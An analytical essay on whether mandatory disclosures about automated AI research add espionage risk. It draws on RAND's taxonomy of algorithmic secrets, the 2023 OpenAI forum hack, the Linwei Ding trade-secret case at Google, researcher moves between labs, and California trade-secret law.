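# Does Disclosure Add to the Espionage Risk Facing AI Research Secrets That Already Leak?

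## What marginal espionage risk means and why it is disputed

AI companies now use their own AI systems to help build new ones. The systems write code, run experiments and sometimes choose which experiments to try. This automated AI research worries people outside the companies because it could make AI development much faster while fewer humans see it happen. Several laws and proposals would have developers report how far the automation has gone, either publicly or confidentially to a regulator or another named recipient.

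The standard objection to public reports is that foreign intelligence services and competitors can read them too. A weaker form of the objection applies to confidential reports, since a regulator's files are one more place to steal from. Supporters of reporting reply that these readers already know most of what a report would contain, because researchers change employers and talk, companies publish papers, and hackers break in. Opponents answer that a formal report is more exact than gossip and much easier to believe. These claims can both be true. The dispute is about how much risk a report adds, which depends on which secrets are at stake.

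### What developers keep secret

RAND, an American research organisation that works on security policy, has published a detailed account of these secrets in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, for example by making them cheaper to train or better at their tasks. Some other writers call this an "algorithmic secret". The definition excludes computer chips, raw data and finished models. It also excludes what the whole field already knows, unless a company has worked that knowledge into its own implementation.

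The RAND team sorts insights by the stage at which developers use them. Training insights apply before and during a model's initial training on data. They include the transformer (the network design behind most language models), scaling laws (formulas that predict how performance grows with a model's size and data) and better ways of cleaning data. Post-training insights improve a model after that expensive first stage, usually at low cost. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Inference insights make a trained model run faster, more cheaply or with better results, for instance by storing its numbers with fewer digits or by adding software that lets it work in steps.

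Between 2012 and 2023, according to figures RAND cites, these tricks halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. Developers meanwhile increased the computing power they put into training about fivefold a year. The two effects multiply, so a developer cut off from new tricks would lose a large part of its yearly progress even if it kept buying chips.

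A thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run that one model immediately. A research insight can't be run, but it may improve every model trained afterwards. Stealing it benefits the thief only if they have enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use it, or can sell it to someone who does.

How hard an insight is to keep secret depends first on its size. One person can memorise a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain, but not a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. Access also matters, because when many engineers need a technique for their daily work, more people can leak it or have it stolen. The same training recipe may also exist in several media, such as code, an internal document and its developers' memories, and each is open to a different method of collection. The last property on the defensive side is observability,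 meaning how much outsiders can infer from a system's behaviour. Some training tricks leave no visible trace, while others show as soon as the product is released. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that published benchmark results can partly give away a model's architecture, and a report might contain such results.

An insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or somebody else finds it independently. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders recall, for example, that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws when DeepMind published them. These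 laws describe how best to divide a computing budget between model size and data. A spy who stole them from one of the three companies just before publication would have gained something that the other two already had and that everyone was about to get.

The RAND team found no strong relation between how valuable an insight is and how much information it takes to convey. The core of the transformer, for example, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The team's framework helps in judging which insights are easy to lose, but the team did not try to estimate how much damage the theft of any particular insight would do.

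### Method, status and the baseline

RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight covers only method information, meaning knowledge of how to do something. A report on automated AI research would consist largely of status information, meaning knowledge of how far a developer has got, such as the share of research tasks its agents complete or how much faster its projects now run. These figures fall outside RAND's definition because they don't describe a technique.

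The same properties apply to a status figure. It is about as small as a secret can be, and it is soon out of date because next quarter's figure will replace it. Many employees may know it roughly, and anyone who uses the company's released products can guess part of it. Rough versions therefore probably leak very easily, while the exact figure probably stays in an internal document that few outsiders have reason to steal.

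A leak of method information does not show that status information has leaked, or the reverse. An engineer who moves to a competitor may bring a full training recipe without knowing what share of the old employer's research AI agents now do. Someone boasting at a party may reveal that share without revealing any code. Arguments about disclosure often conflate the two kinds of information, usually by citing a theft of code or designs as proof that foreign governments already know how far American companies have progressed.

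Baseline leakage is what a rival or foreign state would learn about a developer's research if no report were required. Marginal exposure is what a report lets it learn or do beyond that. Marginal exposure is the espionage risk that reporting adds, and it has to be worked out separately for method and for status. It also differs between readers. A state with a capable intelligence service has a high baseline and a small open-source developer has a low one, so the developer could learn a lot from a page whose contents the state already knew.

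The baseline risk for method information is almost certainly above zero. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member testifying to the US Senate, listed cyber intrusions and insider threats among the ways Chinese companies could acquire algorithmic secrets. She also warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest on theft alone, since Chinese researchers make real discoveries themselves. Independent discovery also lowers marginal exposure, because a rival that would have found a technique anyway gains only time from being told.

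The best evidence about status information is less solid. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and his co-author Anders guessed that if Shlegeris could see what an employee of one leading company sees, he would learn about as much as from seeing two and a half months into the future. Shlegeris is a well-connected outsider who hears industry rumours and regularly talks to company researchers. Company staff whom he asked gave similar estimates. This is a personal guess about information useful for AI safety, and a competitor looking for a recipe would value the information differently. Still, it suggests that the gap between a well-connected outsider and an insider was modest when they wrote.

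Their breakdown is more useful than the headline number. On capabilities, they note that OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and they think such gaps have since shrunk because competition pushes companies to release models quickly. On algorithms, they doubt that the companies know much that outsiders don't, since models that anyone can download are not far behind. They concede that the developers of those models probably trained them partly on the outputs of closed models, so the lag in technique is larger than the lag in performance.

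They also expect the situation to change. A company whose AI systems had sped up its own research might get far enough ahead to stop releasing its best models promptly, and the gossip might stop too. Less status information would then get out without reports, just when governments most wanted them, so the marginal exposure from each report would rise. The argument that the information leaks anyway would then be weaker.

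### The 2025 exchange

Both positions appear briefly in the discussion under a post by Daniel Kokotajlo on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Kokotajlo worked on policy research at OpenAI until April 2024. In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he left after gradually losing hope that the company would become able to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI) responsibly. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

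Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, predicted that the first company to build AGI would hide it for months, leaving a few dozen people to judge whether it was safe. To prevent this, he proposed that once a company's models passed a set score, it should publish its best internal results on every capability measure of interest. He also wanted the company to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it used internally, publish a document arguing that it was not endangering anyone, and let employees criticise that document freely.

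He had once thought openness was harmful because announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he had changed his mind and gave the cost less weight. He expected China's government to find out what was happening anyway, through spying and hacking. He thought some of what a company published, such as its safety arguments, would not help anybody build AI faster. He also expected rivals to be racing about as hard as they could regardless of what anyone announced. He compared the situation to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, which Stalin knew more about than the US Congress did.

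These reasons are independent. The claim about spying concerns baseline leakage, while the claim about racing concerns decisions and, if true, means disclosure would do little harm even if China's spies had found nothing. The support for the spying claim is also weaker than it sounds. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo reported that security experts at major AI companies assume China's government has probably penetrated the companies already and could take anything it really wanted. This is second-hand testimony from unnamed people, though they are the right people to ask. It also concerns what spies could take, and does not establish whether they have copied the internal charts of research productivity.

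One commenter thought Kokotajlo's measures would speed up other developers a great deal. The published metrics, model access and employees' freedom to talk would point rivals to the right research direction and help them justify and raise very large investments. Rivals could also train their own systems on the models' outputs. The commenter also objected to the Manhattan Project analogy because American companies do not spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project. Less already leaks to American competitors and open-source developers, so they would learn more from a public report.

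The critic objected to a whole package. A report containing only figures would leave out model access, which removes the worry about copying outputs. The worry about research direction still partly applies. Suppose a company publishes twenty internal scores and one of them, for long research tasks, doubles within a quarter. A rival learns that such a jump is possible and roughly where to look for its cause, so information about status becomes a hint about method. One overall percentage would reveal much less. The worry about investment remains almost entirely, because a finance ministry or a board of directors can decide to spend more without knowing the method, as long as it believes the money will buy something.

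The critic held these views tentatively and suggested that the disagreement might be about how large the speed-up would be. The critic added that disclosure might even slow the field by reducing the reward for investing in secrets that will not stay secret, but was unsure how far to trust that kind of reasoning.

Another commenter defended disclosure, arguing that the critic had given good reasons for a single company not to publish by choice, but that a rule binding every company should be judged by its effect on the whole industry. The commenter questioned whether companies would spend more on safety if their American competitors were further behind, and asked how that would compare with the benefit of getting more people involved. The commenter added that people in the industry and investors probably already know what is going on, but that it is hard to get a wider response because everyone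 else can dismiss the rumours as hype.

The remark both helps and hurts the case for reports. On this account, the public lacks a reason to believe the information, and a company supplies one by signing a report under threat of a penalty if it is false. But the report would give the same reason to a foreign official who has been hearing the same rumours and whose superiors have been calling them hype. Reports also tend to be more precise than rumours. "The agents do a lot of the research now" becomes "the agents complete 40% of tasks that take a person half a day". This credibility and precision make a report useful to a legislator, but also to a spy who has no better source. Defenders of reports therefore have to argue that spies already have better sources than the reports, while legislators don't.

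By 2026 some proposals called for more disclosure than this argument can justify. *AI 2040*, a plan from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, calls for "total research transparency", which would have developers disclose every algorithmic innovation to the public at once. The LessWrong essay *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* describes that plan as unworkable without a sweeping international agreement. It proposes a milder scheme that would make companies let researchers at other companies use their internal models, and it concedes that this would probably speed up AI progress in the short term by bringing lagging firms back into the race. Only supporters of narrower reports about status can argue that disclosure adds little to what rivals know, because both of these schemes are meant to share the advantage.

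### How far a report moves a belief

A calculation with invented numbers shows what "more credible than a leak" can amount to. Suppose a foreign analyst is considering the claim that an American laboratory's AI agents now complete half of the research tasks given to them, and puts the odds that it is true at 1:4, a probability of 20%.

New evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a factor equal to how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Rumours of breakthroughs circulate whether or not there has been one, so let the factor for a rumour be 3. A rumour then raises odds of 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. A company that would face a penalty for a false statement seldom makes one, so let the factor for a formal report be 20. The report then raises the odds from 3:4 to 15:1, a probability of 94%.

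If the analyst has a stolen internal document instead of the rumour, and it is as strong evidence as the report, it multiplies the odds by 20, to 5:1, or 83%, before any report appears. The report then multiplies them by 20 again, to 100:1, or 99%.

| What the analyst already holds | Belief before the report | Belief after the report |
|---|---|---|
| A rumour | 43% | 94% |
| A stolen document as strong as the report | 83% | 99% |
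| A stolen draft of the same report | 83% | about 83% |

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. This means that hearing the rumour must not make the report more likely to appear, either when the claim is true or when it is false. This condition fails in the last row. If the spy stole a draft of the report, the report is almost certain to be published whether its figures are right or wrong, so the analyst learns almost nothing new from its publication. Real leaks will often be partly dependent, since a company's documents, its employees' gossip and its official reports all draw on the same internal measurements.

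Assuming independence, the report adds 51 percentage points to the belief of the analyst with the rumour and 16 to that of the analyst with the document. But a change of belief matters only if it changes a decision, so the smaller increase does not by itself show that espionage makes disclosure nearly harmless. If each analyst's government will fund a crash programme once its belief passes 75%, the report triggers the programme only in the country with the rumour, because the country with the stolen document has already started. If the threshold is 90%, the report triggers the programme in both countries. At 97%, it triggers the programme only in the country with the document, and the country with the rumour ends just short of the threshold. Successful espionage therefore makes a report harmless only when the stolen information has already moved the government past its threshold, or when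 nothing in the report could do so.

Kokotajlo believes rivals will race flat out whatever anyone announces, which implies that no future announcement could make them speed up. His critic thinks large sums of money are still uncommitted and could be drawn in if investors had a reason. Neither offered evidence on this question, where it would help most.

A report may also give a government reason not to speed up. If it shows that a laboratory is doing worse than rumoured, the analyst's estimate of the laboratory's progress falls and the crash programme loses its rationale. *Racing to Ruin*, a game-theory paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, models two firms that compete in research under the threat of a disaster. As summarised in Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the firms can sustain a slowdown if each can see something of the other's progress and can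 regard the other as trustworthy and rational. Two firms in a model are very different from the US and Chinese governments, and the trust condition is hard to meet. But where it holds, a credible report of a rival's progress could help persuade a government to wait.

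## Two known thefts: OpenAI's internal forum and Google's computing files

How much a report adds to the espionage risk depends on what its foreign readers already have, and two thefts from American AI developers give some direct evidence of that. In early 2023, a hacker got hold of conversations among OpenAI's staff. At Google, engineer Linwei Ding began copying documents about the company's AI supercomputers in 2022 and later offered to build a similar machine for investors in China. The Google case is far better documented because it went to trial.

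### The forum breach

The New York Times reported the OpenAI theft in July 2024, in an article The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. The hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. Two people who knew about the incident told the Times that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

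OpenAI's executives told the staff about the break-in at a company meeting in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or other law enforcement. As far as they knew, the hacker was acting privately and had no link to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security.

OpenAI may have been right that the hacker was a private individual, but a private individual can still sell what they steal. The company also reached its view without the FBI, which is better placed to find a foreign connection. The Times did not report how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted, which conversations the hacker copied or whether any rival ever used them, so the value of the theft is guesswork. Kokotajlo's remark that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did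 applies here on a small scale, because a stranger held details of OpenAI's technology for more than a year and the company did not report the theft to the authorities.

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical programmes at OpenAI aimed at keeping future AI from doing serious harm, sent the board of directors a memo. He argued that the company was doing too little to stop China's government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets, and he made the same case in a long essay in 2024. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, and public evidence does not settle why. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but that the real motive was political. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report by the news site The Information that the alleged leak was to journalists. An OpenAI spokesperson told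 the Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

Whether Aschenbrenner was right about security matters more here than the dispute over his dismissal. If the executives identified the hacker correctly, one person without a government's resources got into the forum where OpenAI's researchers discussed their work. A state intelligence service could presumably have done the same in 2023. It is harder to say what one could do now, because by mid-2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were already tightening their security, and OpenAI had put a former head of the US National Security Agency on its board. Some of the risk is permanent. The Times noted that the law forbids OpenAI to turn people away over their nationality, and Matt Knight, the company's head of security, said that it needed the best people and had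 to work out how to handle the risks that came with them.

### Ding's copies

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together as one machine, and Ding helped build such machines at Google. According to the Justice Department's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files he took explained how Google's own AI chips and its systems of graphics processors were designed and how they worked. They also covered the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a network card that Google had designed for these machines.

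Published counts of the files differ because some include everything Ding uploaded and others include only the pages alleged to contain trade secrets. According to The Wire China, a business magazine that reported on the trial, Ding uploaded more than 1,200 documents, totaling over 14,000 pages. Prosecutors alleged that 2,425 of those pages contained 105 trade secrets. The "more than two thousand pages" in the Justice Department's account refers to this smaller set.

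Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal account. A member of Google's security team testified that this stripped out the authors' names and folder locations that the company's monitoring software looked for. The software was also recording about six million uploads and downloads a day. Ding uploaded the first batch, 129 files, on May 21, 2022. That same month he had a video call with the chairman of a Beijing start-up, which offered him the job of chief technology officer in June.

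Google noticed nothing for more than eighteen months. In early December 2023 its security staff found 66 uploaded files, some with information about employees, and suspected that Ding might be planning to leave and take colleagues with him. When an investigator called, Ding denied that he was looking for another job. He was in China and had given his badge to an intern to swipe at the office. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. According to the Justice Department, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which puts the download after that call.

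The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, which, according to the trial record, it did only after an outside tip. In late December 2023, somebody outside the company told Google about a presentation Ding had given in Beijing the month before. Investigators then went through his logs and found the rest of what he had done. Google called in the FBI, whose agents searched his house on January 6, 2024, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

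Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they raised this to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts on August 20 because the evidence did not show that Ding had meant to help China's government or known that he would. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but upheld the theft convictions.

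On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), of the legal news service MLex, reports that Ding also faces two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. In October the US State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four Chinese investment entities, which IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) names. Ding was by then appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

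Anyone who cites the case as proven espionage for the Chinese state is therefore relying on a verdict that no longer stands. It is also doubtful that much reached China. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, or that he had opened them after uploading them. The closest thing to a transfer was a product video for MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator to which he had applied. An executive there watched it in August 2023, and prosecutors said it showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built. Ding could also have shared what he remembered, and he talked about his work at Google in every pitch.

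### How exact and how believable

Conversation on a staff forum is usually hard for an outsider to use, because colleagues leave out what they all know and mix settled results with hunches and ideas that soon fail. The hacker may have picked up some method information, such as a trick somebody recommended, and some status information, such as a remark about how well a new model was doing. Both would have been imprecise but fairly credible, since employees had no reason to mislead a hacker they didn't know was there.

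In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room, as ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports. OpenAI found the device on September 30, fired the engineer and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint does not explain what he wanted the recordings for, and no court has found that he did it. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* describes the room as one for executives. If so, a working recorder would probably have caught more about plans and progress than about training recipes. Of the three cases, this one, if proven, would come closest to a theft of the information that a report on automated research would contain.

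Ding's files were as precise as any official report and probably accurate, since other engineers had to work from them. But they covered computing hardware and the software that runs it. RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight excludes chips, and nothing in the Justice Department's description of the files concerns how much of Google's research was done by AI systems. In the odds calculation above, Ding's 14,000 pages would have a factor of about 1 for the claim that Google's agents now complete half of their research tasks, because the pages would be the same whether or not the claim was true. A government that had every page would therefore learn as much from a report on that subject as a government that had none.

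The files may not have been very useful, even as method information. A recruiter seeking jobs for Ding in China passed on one company's worry that Google had built most of its infrastructure for itself, and that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. In RAND's terms, the knowledge had low transferability. At the trial, Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, said it was very implausible that anyone could reproduce Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Novak was there to help Ding, so his opinion deserves some discount, but the recruiter had no such motive.

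Ding's fundraising offers limited evidence of how far people believe a leak. In April 2023 he and his Beijing partner met three leading venture capital firms in China. Their pitch deck said Ding had led the development of Google's system, although he was a mid-level engineer. None of the firms invested. The incubator MiraclePlus, which normally puts $300,000 into each start-up it admits, took a stake in his later company. But it had asked for references, and prosecutors said Ding gave it the name of a Google vice-president he had never met, with an email address he had set up himself. The day before the incubator was due to call this referee, Ding downloaded a program that disguises the user's voice. It is unclear whether the call took place.

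This gives opponents of disclosure some support. A person who offers to reveal a company's secrets usually wants something in return, and the listener has few ways to check the story. Readers of a report signed under threat of a penalty largely avoid that problem. But Sinovation Ventures, one of the three firms, said it declined because it wanted more detail on how to build the product, so that it could judge whether the plan would work. It already accepted that there was demand. A report on the status of automated research would not have supplied the missing detail. This is weak evidence, since it is one investor's reason, given to a start-up in 2023 and relayed by a consultant, but it is a rare record of what someone deciding whether to fund an AI project in China said they lacked.

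### Thefts that nobody has found

Defenders of disclosure can answer that these are only the two cases that came to light, and that both did so by luck. The public learned of the OpenAI breach because two people talked to a reporter more than a year later. Google had closed its inquiry into Ding and reopened it after a tip from a stranger.

Ding was also unusually easy to catch. He stood on a stage in Beijing beside a slide with a promise to replicate and upgrade Google's platform. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases show similar but less blatant behaviour. A professional who copied the same files and kept quiet would probably have got away with it. Known thefts are therefore probably a small part of the total, with careless thieves heavily over-represented.

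The two known thefts don't show what share of all thefts becomes public. If one in ten does, they suggest about twenty thefts in all, and if one in a hundred does, about two hundred. The argument that some thefts go undetected would also sound just as convincing if none did, because the public record would look the same. It is a good reason not to treat that record as complete, but we can't use it to estimate how many thefts there have been.

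A theft makes a report redundant only if the thief took the same information that the report contains, recently enough for it to be current, and the information reached the reader people are worried about. The forum breach may have included some status information, but it happened in 2023, and the company thought the hacker was acting alone. Ding took the wrong kind of information, and prosecutors could not show that he passed the files to anybody. Neither case is an example of what defenders of disclosure need, and many more cases like them would not be either.

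Their argument is stronger if it starts from what thieves can do rather than how many thefts are known. A lone hacker apparently carried out one of these thefts, and the other took little more than copying and pasting. A patient state service should manage at least as much, which fits the assumption Kokotajlo reported from company security experts that China's government could take anything it really wanted. Status information would be among the easier things to take, because employees and managers share progress figures in internal messages, and a service already reading those messages will come across the figures without looking for them. For a state with that access, the baseline risk of theft for status information is probably high.

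### A theft ends, a report recurs

Even a capable intelligence service needs a way in, and every use of it carries some risk that the company will notice and close it. A service that can reach a company's most valuable files may not want to risk that access for one percentage. If the company publishes the percentage, the service can put its effort into stealing training recipes instead. This harm from disclosure is easy to miss, because it shows up as a better-targeted theft of something the report never mentioned. It is probably small where the service already reads the company's messages every day, since taking one more figure then adds almost no effort or risk.

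A thief also gets only what exists at the time of the theft. The Justice Department says Ding took the trade secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, so his copies contained nothing Google worked out afterwards. A chip design may stay useful for years, but a figure for the share of research done by AI goes out of date within months, and a required report would supply a new one on schedule.

An invented example shows how much the reporting schedule matters. Suppose a company must report one figure every quarter, and a foreign service has an 80% chance of stealing each figure before the report appears. Over two years, or eight reports, the service would miss 1.6 figures on average. If its success in one quarter doesn't affect its chances in the next, its chance of stealing all eight is about 17% (0.8^8). There is therefore about an 83% chance that it would learn at least one figure from the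 reports that it had failed to steal.

The missing figure may not be worth much. An intelligence service that knows the figure was 40% in the first quarter and 50% in the third can guess about 45% for the second. The missing figure matters mainly when it is the latest one or when progress has suddenly jumped. Sudden jumps are also what legislators most want to hear about.

More realistically, success in one quarter makes success in the next more likely, because an intruder who gets into a network tends to stay there. In the extreme case, the service has an 80% chance of getting all eight figures and a 20% chance of getting none. It still misses 1.6 figures on average, but it learns nothing from the reports in the first case and all eight figures in the second. Two people could agree on how much leaks on average and still disagree about whether to publish, because one is thinking about the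 likely case and the other about the worst case.

If OpenAI was right, the lone hacker who broke into its forum worked for no government. The hacker may have told no one, so the stolen information may not have reached China's government, Google or a university laboratory. A public report would reach all of them on the same day. Judging how much a report would add to an earlier leak therefore requires knowing who received the leaked information.

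Engineers can also carry knowledge to a rival without stealing documents, as Ding knew. In August 2022 his Beijing partner asked him to tell the start-up's software team about Google's internal network, and asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents but not what a person knew after leaving the job. He had an obvious interest in believing this, but an engineer who takes only what he remembers uploads no files and leaves no record in the logs for Google's investigators to find.

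## Researchers who change employers and talk outside work

Senior researchers at American AI companies often move straight to a competitor and take what they remember with them. Meta did much of the hiring in 2025, while it was building a superintelligence laboratory under Alexandr Wang. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Shengjia Zhao, who had helped build ChatGPT at OpenAI, would be the laboratory's chief scientist. Meta had reportedly offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars and even billions (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*).

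In January 2026 OpenAI rehired three members of the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. In June Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known scientists within days of each other, as Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reported. By that summer, several of Meta's expensive recruits had left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

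| Researcher | Earlier role | New employer | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shengjia Zhao | Researcher at OpenAI | Meta, as chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory | 2025 |
| Daniel Gross | Co-founder and chief executive of Safe Superintelligence | Meta | 2025 |
| Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder of Thinking Machines | Meta | Late 2025 |
| Barret Zoph and Luke Metz | Co-founders of Thinking Machines, earlier at OpenAI | OpenAI (Zoph had left again by June) | January 2026 |
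| Sam Schoenholz | Founding team of Thinking Machines, earlier at OpenAI | OpenAI | January 2026 |
| Noam Shazeer | Google DeepMind; co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer | OpenAI | June 2026 |
| John Jumper | Google DeepMind; shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold | Anthropic | June 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | Co-founder of Thinking Machines, earlier at OpenAI | OpenAI, reportedly to work on AI systems that help build their successors | Summer 2026 |

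Researchers who change employers take method information with them. Axios notes that they bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments, neither of which is in any paper or code. They also know which approaches failed. An approach that a company abandons after months of work leaves no trace in its products, so a former employee may be the only person who can tell a competitor to avoid it.

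A recruit also knows roughly how much of the old employer's research was being done by AI agents, which is status information. Weng's reported new job is in the field that the proposed reports would cover. But while the new employer can check a training trick by trying it, it has no way to check a recruit's account of how productive another company's agents were. The recruit's knowledge also ends on their last day at the old job. A company that hires from the same competitor every few months can partly make up for both problems by comparing what the recruits tell it.

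### What a researcher may take in memory

Ding was wrong to tell his partner that confidentiality rules covered only documents, because a secret training recipe is still a trade secret when somebody memorises it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act applies when someone acquires, discloses or uses a secret by improper means. A departing researcher may freely use general skills and anything already known in the field. Remembering the recipe is also legal, but telling the new employer or using it there is not.

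Most of the leading American laboratories are in California, where the courts make it unusually easy to change jobs. The trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler explains why in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* and in her earlier posts on the same cases. The state has a strong policy against contracts that forbid people to work for a competitor. Its courts also reject the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which many other American jurisdictions accept. Under that doctrine, a company can go to court before any misuse has happened and argue that a former employee in a similar new job could not help using its secrets. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California court refused to adopt the doctrine because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a ban on competing. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), another held that possessing a trade secret without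 using it is not misappropriation.

A researcher in San Francisco can therefore leave one laboratory on Friday and start at a competitor on Monday, while everything they know is still current. This matters most for status information, which becomes outdated fastest.

It is hard to tell whether a researcher is using a secret or drawing on experience. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the RAND team, point out that former employees may not recognise that something they know is proprietary. Someone who remembers that an approach failed at their last company may steer the new team towards something else, and nobody, including that person, will know that a secret influenced the decision.

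New employers have good reason to refuse files. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk of the law firm Fenwick advise AI companies to have recruits certify that they hold none of a former employer's confidential information, and to monitor their own staff more closely when they start interviewing elsewhere. The law is therefore much better at stopping documents than memories. What researchers remember is usually less precise than Ding's pages were, because few people can reproduce a configuration file from memory.

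### The lawsuits between AI companies

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tested these rules. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and in September it sued OpenAI itself. According to Beck Reed Riden, it alleged that eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer. Li had allegedly uploaded xAI's whole source code to a personal cloud account, and a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied code to his own device. The secrets xAI listed also included product roadmaps, future research directions and confidential performance metrics. Roadmaps and performance metrics are largely status information, so at least one developer thinks such information is valuable enough to sue over.

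OpenAI answered that Li had never worked there and that Fraiture had deleted his copies before he joined. Early on, xAI had won a temporary order that barred Li from any job at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. Because Li never started there, xAI could not plausibly claim that OpenAI had used anything he took.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). xAI filed a new version in March, which she dismissed on June 15, this time without leave to amend. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking a new hire about past work is not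 the same as encouraging theft, and that a contrary rule would expose employers to liability whenever they asked a candidate about earlier projects.

Lin ruled on what xAI had alleged about OpenAI's conduct, and the case ended before anybody examined OpenAI's systems, so the outcome is not evidence that nothing leaked. The outcome does suggest that a company runs little legal risk in California by hiring a competitor's engineers and asking what they worked on.

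Even if a suit survived, the court would have trouble measuring the leak. Tishler compares the xAI case with *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a case about self-driving cars in which the judge inferred copying partly from how quickly the defendant's company had progressed. The company had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a key employee left the plaintiff, and an expert said nobody could have developed it independently in that time. AI companies, however, constantly release new capabilities, so an outsider can seldom tell a stolen improvement from an original one. Court records are therefore unlikely to yield an estimate of how much knowledge moves between laboratories.

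Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, is about consumer hardware, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*, so most of it has no bearing on algorithmic insights. The relevant allegation, reported by Axios, is that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from job applicants. OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit, and by late October the defendants had agreed to a forensic inspection, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). OpenAI has since alleged that one of its own former employees gave Apple confidential files about an unreleased AI product, as Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports. If interviews leak as Apple alleges, a count of people who changed jobs understates the leakage,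 because companies interview many more people than they hire.

### Parties, conferences and office windows

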